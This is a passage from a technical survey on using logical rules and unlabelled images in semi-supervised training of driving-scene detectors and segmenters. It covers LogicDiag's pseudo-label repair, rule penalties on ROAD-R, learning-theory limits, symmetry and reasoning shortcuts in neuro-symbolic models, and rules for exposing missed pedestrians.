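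In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) found that a network trained naively on its own pseudo-labels overfits to the wrong ones, a problem known as confirmation bias. They reduced it by blending pairs of training images, along with their labels, and by setting a minimum number of labelled images per batch. According to *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), the bias becomes more severe as labels become scarcer. Wrong pseudo-labels are usually most common early in training, and extra pseudo-labels from another source helped more at that stage than later.

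Strong alterations are also an important defence, as *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Consistency in Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) showed on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs. The scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and correct regions for each class, as a percentage of the area they cover together, averaged over all classes.

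| Training method | 92 labelled images | 366 | 1,464 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 45.1 | 64.8 | 73.5 |
| Pseudo-labels, no strong alterations | 39.5 | 65.5 | 74.6 |
| Pseudo-labels with CutMix | 56.7 | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| Pseudo-labels with CutMix and colour changes | 63.9 | 75.5 | 79.2 |

With 92 labelled images, adding the unlabelled images made the network worse when there were no strong alterations, but raised its score by almost 19 points when there were both kinds of alteration.

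The confidence filter seems less important. Yang and colleagues set the threshold to 0.95 on PASCAL but to zero on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, so they used every pseudo-label there. On COCO, a larger collection of everyday photographs, their filter discarded around 15% of the pixels. Unlike a filter, which can only remove a doubtful label, a rule may also indicate the correct one.

### Two ways to add rules

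The simpler method is to calculate the rule penalty on unlabelled images as well as labelled ones. It needs no pseudo-labels, because the penalty depends only on the network's scores.

Suppose a detector gives a traffic light 0.9 for red and 0.8 for green. Under the product relaxation, the penalty for breaking "not red or not green" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A small cut in the green score reduces the penalty by 0.9 times the cut, while a small cut in the red score reduces it by 0.8 times the cut. Training therefore lowers green faster, which strengthens the detector's existing preference for red. If the light is actually green, the penalty pushes the detector in the wrong direction.

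The other method is to repair the pseudo-labels. A reasoning program checks the teacher's output for contradictions, selects which labels to change, and gives the student a definite answer, such as "red and not green". This answer is equivalent to a human label if the repair is correct, but if it is wrong, the student learns from an error that no longer looks doubtful.

In *Logic-induced Diagnostic Reasoning for Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that penalties only encourage consistent outputs and so allow errors to accumulate, especially early in training. Their system, LogicDiag, instead repairs errors with a reasoning step, which replaces the confidence filter.

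### How LogicDiag repairs a pixel

LogicDiag takes its rules from a class tree. The network has a separate yes-or-no output for every class and every superclass, and the tree provides three kinds of rule:

- Composition: a pixel with a class label also has the label of its superclass, so a cat is an animal.
- Decomposition: a pixel with a superclass label also has at least one of its subclasses, so an animal must be a cat, a dog or another listed animal.
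- Exclusion: a pixel can't have two competing labels from the same level of the tree, so an animal is not a vehicle.

In an invented example, the tree has two superclasses, animal, with the subclass cat, and vehicle, with the subclass car. For one pixel, the network outputs 0.9 for cat, 0.8 for animal, 0.6 for vehicle and 0.2 for car. With a threshold of 0.5, the pixel counts as cat, animal and vehicle, but not car.

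These labels conflict with two rules. Nothing can be both an animal and a vehicle, and every vehicle in this tree has to be a car.

LogicDiag then looks for diagnoses, which are sets of outputs that may be faulty and that would remove the conflict if all of them were switched. A diagnosis is minimal if no smaller part of it would remove the conflict. There are two minimal diagnoses here. In one, only "vehicle" is wrong, and in the other, "cat", "animal" and "not car" are all wrong. Deleting all three of the pixel's labels would also satisfy the rules, but this isn't minimal because deleting "vehicle" is enough.

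To choose between the diagnoses, LogicDiag estimates how likely each output is to be right. It first calculates a degree of conflict, which is the average amount by which the output breaks the rules that apply to it. "Vehicle" breaks the decomposition rule by 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48, because its only subclass has a low score. It also breaks the exclusion rule by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so its degree of conflict is 0.48. LogicDiag then multiplies the network's confidence in the output by one minus the degree of conflict, which gives 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312 for "vehicle".

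| Output | Network's confidence | Degree of conflict | Estimated chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.738 |
| Animal | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.576 |
| Vehicle | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.312 |
| Not car | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.696 |

The likelihood of a diagnosis is the product of one probability per output: the probability that the output is wrong if the diagnosis marks it as wrong, and that it is right otherwise. If only "vehicle" is wrong, this is 0.738 × 0.576 × 0.696 × (1 − 0.312), or about 0.204. If only the other three are wrong, it is about 0.011. The first diagnosis therefore has about 95% of the combined likelihood.

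LogicDiag picks one diagnosis at random, weighted by these likelihoods. In about 95% of cases, it removes "vehicle", and the student learns that the pixel is a cat and an animal. The full system follows the same steps but averages the degree of conflict over a batch of pixels.

Under the rules, the original labels can't all be right, but LogicDiag relies largely on the network's own scores to choose which ones to change. If this pixel belonged to a car that the network had badly misclassified, LogicDiag would probably make the labels consistent but still wrong.

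### LogicDiag's results

Liang and colleagues tested LogicDiag on PASCAL, whose class tree has 4 superclasses; Cityscapes, with 19 classes in 6 superclasses; and COCO, with 80 classes in a three-level tree. The table compares it with UniMatch, a rule-free method that Yang and colleagues developed from FixMatch. UniMatch trains on two strongly altered copies of each image and on a third version for which it randomly deletes half of the network's internal feature channels. On each dataset, both methods used the same kind of pretrained network.

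| Dataset | Labelled images | Labelled images only | UniMatch (no rules) | LogicDiag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | 92 | 45.1 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| | 183 | 55.3 | 77.2 | 76.7 |
| | 366 | 64.8 | 78.8 | 77.9 |
| | 732 | 69.7 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| Cityscapes | 186 | 66.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| | 372 | 72.8 | 77.9 | 78.9 |
| | 744 | 75.0 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| | 1,488 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| COCO | 232 | 22.9 | 31.9 | 33.1 |
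| | 463 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| | 925 | 33.6 | 44.4 | 45.4 |
| | 1,849 | 37.8 | 48.2 | 48.8 |
| | 3,697 | 42.2 | 49.8 | 50.5 |

Liang and colleagues did not include UniMatch in their comparison. They emphasise their method's lead of 4.15 points over MKD, another method without rules, with 92 PASCAL labels. This lead shrinks to 0.73 points with 732 labels. GTA-Seg, also in their table, outperforms MKD at 92 labels, and the lead over it is 3.2 points. They conclude that rules help most when labels are scarce. That holds on PASCAL, but on COCO the lead over MKD stays between about 2 and 3.5 points at every number of labels.

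The LogicDiag paper also reports results from adding the method's parts one at a time. The final score matches the 92-label PASCAL result, so these tests appear to use that set.

| Version | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher-student training | 68.02 |
| With outputs for superclasses | 69.15 |
| With repair, choosing equally among minimal diagnoses | 71.83 |
| With repair, choosing by likelihood | 73.25 |

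Repair accounts for 4.1 of the 5.2 points, and it lengthened training by less than 5%. Always taking the most likely diagnosis gave 72.61, slightly worse than drawing one at random according to the likelihoods. Liang and colleagues think the random draw helps the system escape wrong corrections that look plausible.

Used alone, decomposition rules raised the score from 69.15 to 72.47, composition rules to 72.25 and exclusion rules to 71.31. Exclusion rules helped least, which is discouraging for ROAD-R, whose rules are mostly exclusions.

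Liang and colleagues tested whether the content of the rules matters by replacing the official tree with a random one that had the same number of superclasses and the same number of classes in each. A cat might share a superclass with a bus, for example. The score fell to 67.11, about a point below training without a tree, so the extra outputs and the repair procedure can't explain the gain by themselves. But a random tree also gives the student false information, so the 6.1-point gap between the two trees overstates the benefit of true rules. The 5.2-point gain over training without a tree is a better measure.

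### Rule penalties on unlabelled driving videos

Stoian and colleagues tested the penalty method on ROAD-R by training the same video detector on different shares of the labels. With 50% of the labels, the Łukasiewicz penalty raised mAP by 2.51 points to 34.07, slightly higher than the detector scored with all the labels and no rules. With 75%, the best gain was only 0.82 points.

The test with unlabelled images used 10% of the training data with labels and another 10% without. The detector scored 24.49 without rules or unlabelled images.

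| Penalty | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images | With unlabelled images and a warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 26.34 | 26.38 | 26.76 |
| Łukasiewicz | 26.24 | 25.48 | 26.75 |
| Product | 24.53 | 25.79 | 27.24 |

At first, unlabelled images made almost no difference to the Gödel version and harmed the Łukasiewicz version. Stoian and colleagues then added a warm-up, training the detector on labelled images alone before introducing the unlabelled images and the penalty, and all three versions improved. This fits what is known about confirmation bias, because an untrained detector's scores carry little information about the image, and the penalty can make them consistent while they are still wrong.

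The best result, 27.24, is 2.75 points above the original detector. The Gödel penalty had already added 1.85 points using labelled images alone, so the unlabelled images and the warm-up together added at most 0.90 to the best earlier score. Stoian and colleagues report no run with a warm-up and only labelled images, so part of the 0.90 may come from the warm-up.

They also did not train a detector with ordinary pseudo-labels on the same unlabelled images. That comparison matters most for judging the rules, because a plain teacher and student might have gained just as much. The scores are also the best of 110 training rounds on the validation data, so a gain of 0.90 could be chance. Even so, the score of 27.24 is slightly higher than the detector's score with twice as many labels and no rules.

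Penalties on unlabelled images carry a risk specific to detectors. A video detector like this one considers about 67,000 candidate boxes per frame, nearly all of them background. Two of ROAD-R's rules require every box to have certain labels, so a penalty on all candidates encourages the detector to predict road users in empty space. The ordinary loss counteracts this only on labelled images. *MOD-CL*, the YOLOv8 system trained with the same rules, reduces the risk in its fully labelled task by applying the penalty only where at least one label scores above 0.5. However, this means the rules cannot affect a pedestrian whose scores are all below 0.5.

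*ROAD-R 2023* (2023), which announces a NeurIPS competition on this dataset, lists as an open question whether background knowledge is useful when labels are few. In one of the two tasks, Giunchiglia and colleagues gave entrants labels for only part of the data and encouraged them to use the rules on the rest.

The entry *MOD-CL* first trains its detector on the labelled videos in the ordinary way. Two small networks then process the detector's output. The corrector adjusts the label scores, and the blender produces the final scores. In every training round, the corrector first learns from unlabelled videos, with the product penalty as its only loss. The corrector and the blender then learn together from labelled videos, with the human labels and ten times the rule penalty.

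The detector alone reached an mAP of 0.2633, and the two extra networks raised this to 0.2662. On the 100-point scale used above, the extra networks added 0.3 points, while the detector alone beat the competition's baseline of 0.18 by about 8 points.

Even this small gain may not come from the unlabelled videos. The extra networks add capacity and train further on the labelled videos, where they also use the rules. *MOD-CL* reports no results without the unlabelled stage or without the rules. The detector itself learns nothing from the unlabelled videos, so this design offers no obvious way to find people the detector has missed.

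### How much of the gain comes from knowledge?

The rules in LogicDiag clearly add several points, but an engineer may not need rules to get them. On PASCAL, UniMatch beats LogicDiag by 0.5 to 2 points at every number of labels, even though it trains on smaller images. With 92 labels, its extra altered versions raise the score from 63.9 to 75.2 without any knowledge of what the classes mean.

LogicDiag beats UniMatch on Cityscapes and COCO by 0.2 to 1.5 points. COCO has the largest class tree, which may partly explain the lead, but the two systems also differ in their training settings. Later methods have overtaken LogicDiag on street scenes. *UniMatch V2* reports that BeyondPixels, a 2024 method without rules, scores higher than LogicDiag at every number of labels on both PASCAL and Cityscapes, with the same pretrained network.

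Rules may still fix some errors that other techniques miss, and vice versa. With 92 labelled images, MKD scored 69.10 and LogicDiag 73.25, while the two combined scored 74.70. Adding LogicDiag's repair to UniMatch or BeyondPixels would be a harder test of this.

Repairing pseudo-labels doesn't require rules either. *REPL* (Kwon, Park and Kwak, 2026) repairs pseudo-labels for laser scans with a second network, called a refiner. The system keeps a pseudo-label if the teacher and the student agree on it and both are confident. It blanks out the rest, and the refiner fills the gaps using the scan and the remaining labels. The refiner learns to do this mainly on labelled scans, where the correct answers are available.

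With labels for 1% of the driving dataset nuScenes, training on labelled scans alone gave an mIoU of 50.9. Discarding doubtful pseudo-labels gave 53.5, keeping them all gave 54.3, and repairing them gave 60.0. The 60.0 includes the refiner's correction of the finished network's output. Without that correction, the score was 57.0, so better training accounts for only about half of the gain over keeping all the pseudo-labels. Repair improved the pseudo-labels for 14 of the 16 classes, including pedestrians, whose score rose by 6.5 points.

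Kwon and colleagues also worked out when repair helps. Let π be the share of suspected labels that are really wrong, q the share of wrong ones that the refiner corrects, and r the share of right ones that it spoils. Repair improves the labels if πq > (1 − π)r, which they write as:

π > r / (q + r)

In the experiment with 1% of the labels on another dataset, SemanticKITTI, π was 0.917, so repair would have helped even if the refiner had spoiled correct labels at eleven times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones.

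If a pixel's labels contradict a true rule, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement between a teacher and a student network is only a sign of a possible error, and it doesn't occur when both are confidently wrong in the same way, a limitation Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. A rule can catch such a shared error, but only if the labels contradict the rule. For example, if both networks confidently label a cyclist as a motorbike and also assign the motorbike's superclass, the labels break no rule in a class tree.

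Rules that connect labels to the image itself may be more useful. *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (Colamonaco, Florea and Maene, 2026) uses rules to improve the pseudo-labels of SAM, a large pretrained model that outlines objects. People have marked every training image with boxes or rough scribbles, so the method is not semi-supervised. On PASCAL, the rules raised the quality of the pseudo-labels from 90.5 to 94.5. The most valuable rule was that neighbouring pixels in the same patch of similar colour should have the same class. Removing it lowered the score by 3.5 points, compared with 2.8 for removing the scribbles and less than 0.7 for removing any other rule.

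The second test, on photographs of the retina, used a more specialised rule. The structures to be outlined are roughly elliptical, so they should not fill the corners of their boxes. Without this rule, the score fell from 77.9 to 32.5. Such shape rules are harder to write for pedestrians and cyclists, whose outlines change as they move.

Better pretraining has brought larger gains than any rule about classes. *UniMatch V2* replaces the older ResNet-101 network with DINOv2, which learned general visual features from a large collection of unlabelled images. The larger of its two DINOv2 models scores 80.8 on Cityscapes after training on 186 labelled images and no unlabelled ones. LogicDiag needed 744 labelled images plus the unlabelled ones to reach 80.2.

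Stronger teachers can also make pseudo-label selection less reliable. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) identifies two problems with selection by confidence that have little effect with ResNet teachers but dominate with teachers such as DINOv2. A rule check does not depend on a confidence threshold in the same way, so it might help with these stronger teachers, but LogicDiag's published results all use the older networks.

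## What can rules not teach without labels?

A detector can learn from unlabelled images only if some assumption connects what an image looks like to what its labels should be. Both the smoothness assumption behind teacher-student training and a list of rules provide such a connection. Both have limits established in learning theory, which matter in the running example because the engineers have rules and night images but no night labels.

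### How rules narrow the choice of models

Maria-Florina Balcan and Avrim Blum (2010), in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe this kind of knowledge as a compatibility function, χ(h, x), which scores from 0 to 1 how well a candidate model h suits an unlabelled example x. For a rule list, the score could be 1 if the model's labels for an image obey every rule and 0 if they break any. The learner averages each candidate's scores over many unlabelled images and discards those with low averages. It then needs labels only to choose among the remaining candidates.

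In the simplest case, the number of candidates is finite, and one of them is always right and obeys every rule. To reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, these numbers of examples are enough:

Unlabelled: (1/ε) · (ln |C| + ln(2/δ))

Labelled: (1/ε) · (ln |C_ε| + ln(2/δ))

Here |C| is the number of candidates, and |C_ε| is the number that break a rule on at most a fraction ε of images. Suppose the rules cut a million candidates to a thousand, and ε and δ are both 0.05. The learner needs about 350 unlabelled and 212 labelled examples. The usual bound for learning without rules is about 336 labelled examples, so discarding 99.9% of the candidates saves only 37% of the labels.

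The saving also depends on the quality of the rules. Because pedestrians do cross away from crossings, even the best detector may sometimes break a rule, and the filter may then discard it. The filter also keeps any bad detector that breaks no rules. The labelled examples must come from the same conditions as the test images, so a thousand clear-day labels do not count as a thousand night labels.

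In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Shai Ben-David, Tyler Lu and Dávid Pál asked how much unlabelled data can help in the worst case, when nothing connects the data to the labels. For example, a learner might have to find an unknown cut-off on a line, such as the brightness above which a light counts as a headlamp. If it knows exactly how common each brightness is, it can stretch the scale until the readings are evenly spread. But the cut-off could still be anywhere on the new scale, and only labelled readings can locate it. For simple problems like this with smoothly distributed data, Ben-David, Lu and Pál proved that perfect knowledge of the unlabelled distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as two.

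They also found that the common assumption that classes form clusters can be misleading. Standard semi-supervised methods may choose a poor boundary between classes even when the data consist of two single-peaked groups, each with its own label.

Learning from real images can be much easier than in the worst case, as the large gains from unlabelled images on PASCAL showed. Those gains depended on an assumption that happened to fit the data, and engineers would have to check whether it still holds in fog.

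### Symbols that play the same role

Some wrong models satisfy the rules as well as the right one does, and no number of unlabelled images can tell them apart. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Verification Learning* when this happens to a network trained without any labels. The network takes images of symbols, such as handwritten digits, and a short program checks whether a reading of them satisfies the rules. The system tries possible readings from the highest-scoring down and trains the network on the first that passes.

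Swapping the names of the symbols can show whether the rules are enough to identify them without labels. A renaming is a symmetry of the rules if every sequence that passes the check still passes and every sequence that fails still fails. Symbols that symmetries can turn into one another form an orbit. The rules can identify a symbol only if its orbit contains no other symbol.

In Sudoku, every row, column and block must contain each digit once. Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a finished grid leaves it valid, as does any other renaming of the digits. All nine digits therefore share one orbit, and the worst-case error is 100%, because a network could sort the images perfectly into nine groups and still give every group the wrong name. If the renaming were random, each digit would have a one-in-nine chance of getting the right name.

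By contrast, the only renaming of the digits that preserves all of addition is the one that changes nothing. For example, swapping the names 1 and 2 turns the true statement 1 + 1 = 2 into 2 + 2 = 1, which is false. Each digit is therefore alone in its orbit, and the worst-case error due to the rules is zero.

Training can still fail to find the answer. Jia and colleagues tested two versions of their system, which rank the possible readings differently, on unlabelled images of sums. One version classified 98.3% of decimal digits correctly and the other 48.8%. In base 3, the first version classified 41.4% correctly and the second 99.9%.

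A network can also pass the check by reading every digit as 0, because 0 + 0 = 00 is valid. Jia and colleagues prevent this by adjusting the network's outputs so that each symbol appears about as often as expected. The same adjustment helps with chess, where the system has to identify pieces from their moves. A queen can make every move that a rook can, so a network that labels every rook a queen never produces an illegal move, but it predicts too many queens. With the expected frequencies, the system identified about 95% of pieces across all six types. This adjustment may not be available for a car at night, because label shift can make the true frequencies unknown.

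Road rules contain symmetries too. The rule "A traffic light is not both red and green" treats the two colours alike, so a detector that swaps them on every light never breaks it. A rule that mentions only one colour, such as one connecting green to traffic driving through the junction, could expose the swap. The small road ontology has the same problem with pedestrians and bicyclists. It distinguishes them only in its definition of a bicyclist, and clauses about single boxes leave out the riding relation in that definition.

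In the running example, the clear-day labels determine which colour is which in daytime images. They also do this for night images, provided the network recognises red lights at night and red lights by day as the same class, which symmetric rules can't help it do.

### When the right action hides the wrong reason

Some datasets label what a driver should do in each image but not what the image contains. Engineers can use these labels to train a two-part system. A network called the concept extractor predicts intermediate facts, or concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and a logical layer then uses rules to derive the action from them.

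*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* defines a reasoning shortcut as a situation in which such a system predicts the labels accurately and obeys the rules, but gives the concepts the wrong meaning. Take the rule:

Stop ⇔ RedLight ∨ Pedestrian

A network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light will still predict "stop" whenever it should, because the rules require stopping for both. Its training loss is as low as a correct network's, so training on more images of the same kind would not correct the error.

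The error becomes dangerous when someone uses the concepts for another purpose. In the paper's example, an ambulance is allowed to pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians in the road. This network would classify a pedestrian in the road as a red light, and the ambulance would drive on.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, derived a formula for the number of ways in which a network can fit the action labels:

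N = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data]

Here g is the true situation in an image, α maps each true situation to the one the network predicts, and β applies the rule to give the action. The bracket equals 1 if α leads to the correct action in every situation that occurs in training, and 0 otherwise. One of the N mappings that meet this condition is correct, so the other N − 1 are shortcuts.

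The formula assumes that each image shows its concepts unambiguously and that each situation leads to exactly one action. It covers only mappings that always give the same report for the same situation. Fog can break the first assumption by making a pedestrian barely visible.

With two concepts, there are four possible situations. Suppose that all of them occur in the training data.

| True situation | Correct action | Reports that lead to this action | Number of choices |
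|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | 1 |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |
| Both | Stop | Red light only, pedestrian only, or both | 3 |

These choices are independent, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings fit the labels. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. Under 15 of the 27, the network fails to report a pedestrian in at least one of the two situations that contain one.

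If M situations lead to the same action, they multiply the number of mappings that fit by M^M. Adding an obstacle as another reason to stop gives seven situations in which the car must stop, and 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings that fit.

Suppose people have labelled the pedestrian concept in every image, so the network must report it correctly. "Neither" still has one possible report. "Red light only" now has one as well, because the network can't report a pedestrian and so must report a red light to account for stopping. Each of the two situations with a pedestrian has two possible reports, because the network must report the pedestrian but can report a red light or not. This leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 mappings. The remaining errors are all about red lights when a pedestrian is present.

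Another approach is to restrict the network so that each concept can depend only on its own true factor. "Red light" can then respond only to real red lights, and "pedestrian" only to real pedestrians. There are four ways to map a yes-or-no fact to a yes-or-no report, so 4 × 4 = 16 mappings are possible. When there is no red light and no pedestrian, the car must go, so both reports must be "no". When there is only a red light, the car must stop, and the pedestrian report is still "no", so the red-light report must be "yes". The same argument applies to pedestrians, so only the correct mapping remains.

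This result depends on the training data covering every situation. If every training image with a red light also contains a pedestrian, the network can always report "no red light" without causing a wrong action. This mapping then fits the training data as well as the correct one. A small collection of night recordings could easily have gaps like this.

Engineers can also count shortcuts before training a model. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program, countrss, that turns the count into a logic problem for a solver. When the data cover every combination of three facts, the program counts 6 mappings for a rule that all three must be true and 24 for a rule that an odd number must be true. With only one training example, the second count rises to 192. The program works on every task in the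 benchmark except the one with real driving images, which does not meet its assumptions.

Even without a shortcut, the same rule can teach some concepts better than others. An image labeled "go" contains neither a red light nor a pedestrian. An image labeled "stop" contains at least one of them, but the label doesn't show which, so it is weaker evidence about either. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes the same imbalance in a task where a network learns digits from the larger of each pair. A pair labeled 0 must be two zeros, but a pair labeled 9 can be a 9 and any digit. Balanced training data therefore do not guarantee similar error rates for all classes.

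### Do real networks take the shortcuts?

A network could in principle learn the correct mapping even when many others fit. Marconato and colleagues tested how often this happens for three methods of combining a network with rules. The tasks were deciding whether an odd number of three facts were true and adding two handwritten digits. The training data covered every combination, and the researchers examined 30 well-trained networks for each method and task.

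All the networks in the first task learned a shortcut, and so did 83% to 100% of those that added digits. None did when each concept could depend only on its own factor. The shortcuts in addition are consistent with the symmetry result, because these networks received both digits at once and could confuse one with the other without changing the sum, whereas Jia and colleagues' network reads each digit separately.

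Reading digits separately was not enough when the data had gaps. In another test, training used only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. With the semantic loss, the F1 score was 99.3 out of 100 for sums but only 0.2 for digits. The networks had given the digits consistent but wrong names that still produced the right sums.

BDD-OIA, a dataset of about 23,000 dashcam images, provides a more realistic test. Its images are labelled for four actions (moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right). They also have human labels for 21 concepts, which researchers can hide during training and then use to check what the network has learned. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, whose logical layer guarantees that its outputs obey the rules. Some versions also had an entropy term, which rewards the network for spreading its predictions over the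 possible values of each concept.

| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Concept labels | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action and concept labels, and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Without concept labels, the system obeyed every rule and predicted actions well, even though it predicted the underlying concepts poorly. Adding the labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about 3. The concept score still reached only about 60, so shortcuts are not the only problem. Some concepts may be hard to see, and the labels for left turns wrongly mark many concepts as absent.

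To test what happens when the rules change, Bortolotti and colleagues made SDD-OIA, a version with computer-generated traffic scenes. DeepProbLog scored 0.80 for actions and 0.49 for concepts on a scale from 0 to 1. Its action score fell to 0.62 when they replaced the original rules with rules that let an ambulance pass red lights in an emergency. The action score of Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic, fell from 0.82 to 0.72.

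A system without rules did better, with its action score falling only from 0.90 to 0.81. It used CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text. Its concept score was just 0.43, although the researchers had to estimate its concepts with a separate, noisy method. Higher concept scores therefore did not reliably go with better performance under the new rules, and pretraining may have mattered more than the logic.

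All these systems learned their concepts with few or no concept labels. A detector that has already learned pedestrians and traffic lights from boxes labelled in clear-day images has a much better starting point, but the experiments do not show how far its concepts would drift during training on unlabelled night images.

### Removing shortcuts and what it costs

The two-concept rule also shows how much different remedies can achieve. The counts below assume that all four situations occur in the training data.

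| Added to the action labels | Mappings that fit | Shortcuts left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 26 | None |
| Reconstruction of the image | 6 | 5 | A second network, which is hard to train on street scenes |
| Labels for pedestrians | 4 | 3 | Annotation |
| A second task with ambulance rules | 4 | 3 | Action labels for the second task |
| Each concept depends only on its own factor | 1 | 0 | A way to separate the objects in the image |

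Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but removing every possible shortcut may require labels for every combination of concepts. The 21 yes-or-no concepts in BDD-OIA have about two million combinations. Prototypes need fewer labels, because the network learns to place each example near a few labelled examples of the same concept. This can work as well as full labelling if the concepts form clear clusters.

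Training on several tasks can replace some concept labels. If an ambulance in an emergency may go exactly when there are no pedestrians, its action labels reveal whether a pedestrian is present, so they have the same effect on the count as labelling pedestrians. In Marconato and colleagues' tests with digits, networks that learned only addition had a concept score of 0, while those that learned both addition and multiplication scored between 98 and 100. It is often unclear which second task would work as well for driving.

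For reconstruction, a second network has to redraw the image from the concepts, which is impossible if two different situations lead to the same report. In the example, "neither" still has one possible report, and the three stop situations must each have a different one. That leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 mappings, including the one that swaps pedestrians and red lights. Reconstruction alone did not improve the concepts in the test with even and odd digits. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes reconstruction as impractical for real street scenes, where the network would first have to isolate a pedestrian from the background.

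Detectors already separate objects to some extent because each object has its own box, but the features inside a box can still contain information about the rest of the scene. This separation also depends on finding the boxes, which is the hard part at night.

Extra rules can also help, even simple exclusions such as "red and green cannot occur together". Suppose a network reports pedestrians as red lights but identifies green lights correctly. When a pedestrian walks out in front of a green light, the network will report both red and green, which breaks the rule. The rule exposes the error only if the training images include such scenes.

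*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* lists ten remedies and the tasks on which researchers have tried them. On BDD-OIA, four of the remedies, including concept labels and prototypes, had failed to prevent all shortcuts, and nobody had evaluated the other six.

If shortcuts remain, the system can at least assign lower confidence to the affected concepts. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) do this in *Bears Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* by training several concept extractors one after another. They reward each extractor for predicting the right actions and for predicting different concepts from the earlier ones. One may learn to label both pedestrians and red lights as pedestrians, while another labels both as red lights. Averaging their predictions then gives low confidence for these two concepts but high confidence for green lights, on which the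 extractors agree.

A single network with a separate score for each concept can't easily represent this kind of doubt. If it gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each and treats them as independent, the implied probability that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The logical layer would then assign a 25% probability to "the car may go", even though both explanations require it to stop. The average of several extractors avoids this because each extractor outputs at least one reason to stop.

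On BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced the calibration error of the concepts (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 84% to 58%. An ordinary group of networks, without the reward for disagreeing about concepts, reduced it only to 79%. For the concepts that decide between moving forward and stopping, BEARS reduced the error from 75% to 14%. At 58%, the overall error is still much too large for anyone to trust the confidence scores.

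BEARS typically needs 5 to 10 extractors, and training time grows in proportion. It can partly make up for the longer training by identifying which concepts most need labels. In a test with simple coloured shapes, choosing labels this way raised concept accuracy above 90% after 50 requests, while random choice levelled off at about 75%.

### Pedestrians without a box

The rules in ROAD-R check the labels on each reported box. If v(cᵢ) is the number of rules that the labels cᵢ on box i break, the total for an image is:

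V = Σᵢ v(cᵢ)

Removing a box removes its term from the sum, so V cannot rise. If there are no boxes, V is zero. A detector can therefore miss any number of pedestrians and still comply perfectly with the rules.

Suppose a night image contains four pedestrians, and a detector gives them scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, it reports only the first, which it correctly labels as a pedestrian and a vulnerable road user. These labels break no rules, so a solver that repairs reported labels has nothing to correct, even though the detector's miss rate is 75%.

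A penalty during training can change the scores of boxes below the threshold, but it may move them in the wrong direction, as it did with the moving car. Suppose the third pedestrian's box scores 0.3 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "vulnerable road user". Under the product relaxation, the rule "a pedestrian is a vulnerable road user" pushes the "pedestrian" score down twice as strongly as it pushes the "vulnerable road user" score up.

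To expose a missed object, a rule has to use evidence from outside that object's box to show that something should be there. For example:

Bicycle(b) ∧ Moving(b) → ∃h (Human(h) ∧ Rides(h, b))

If the detector reports a moving bicycle without a rider, it breaks this rule. Other scene-level rules could use other evidence.

| Possible rule | Evidence | What it could expose | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
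| A moving bicycle has a rider | The bicycle's box and movement | A missed cyclist | The detector misses the bicycle too |
| A person visible just before and just after a frame is usually visible in it | Neighbouring frames | A person who briefly disappears from the output | The detector never finds the person, or something hides them |
| A solid shape above the road surface belongs to an object | A laser scan | A pedestrian with no other objects nearby | Fog weakens or scatters the laser signal |
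| A junction with signals has a traffic light | A map | A missed traffic light | The map is out of date, or a lorry hides the light |
| An image with the label "stop" contains a reason to stop | The action label | A missed pedestrian or red light | The detector reports the wrong reason |

Most of these rules have exceptions, so they would be safer as soft constraints or as a way to select images for people to check. They also don't always show where the missing object is. When the bicycle rule reveals a missing rider, for example, a person or another method still has to draw the box.

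A detector trained on the bicycle rule can satisfy it either by finding the rider or by no longer reporting the bicycle, in which case it misses both. The evidence for such a rule should therefore come from something that training can't change, such as a map, a laser scan or the saved output of an earlier detector.

Action labels meet this condition, and they penalise a detector that reports nothing when a pedestrian is the only reason to stop. But if the light is also red, reporting the light is enough to explain the stop. An image of someone crossing in front of a car waiting at a red light would therefore not train the detector to report the pedestrian.

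## How is a camera detector adapted to new weather, light and places?

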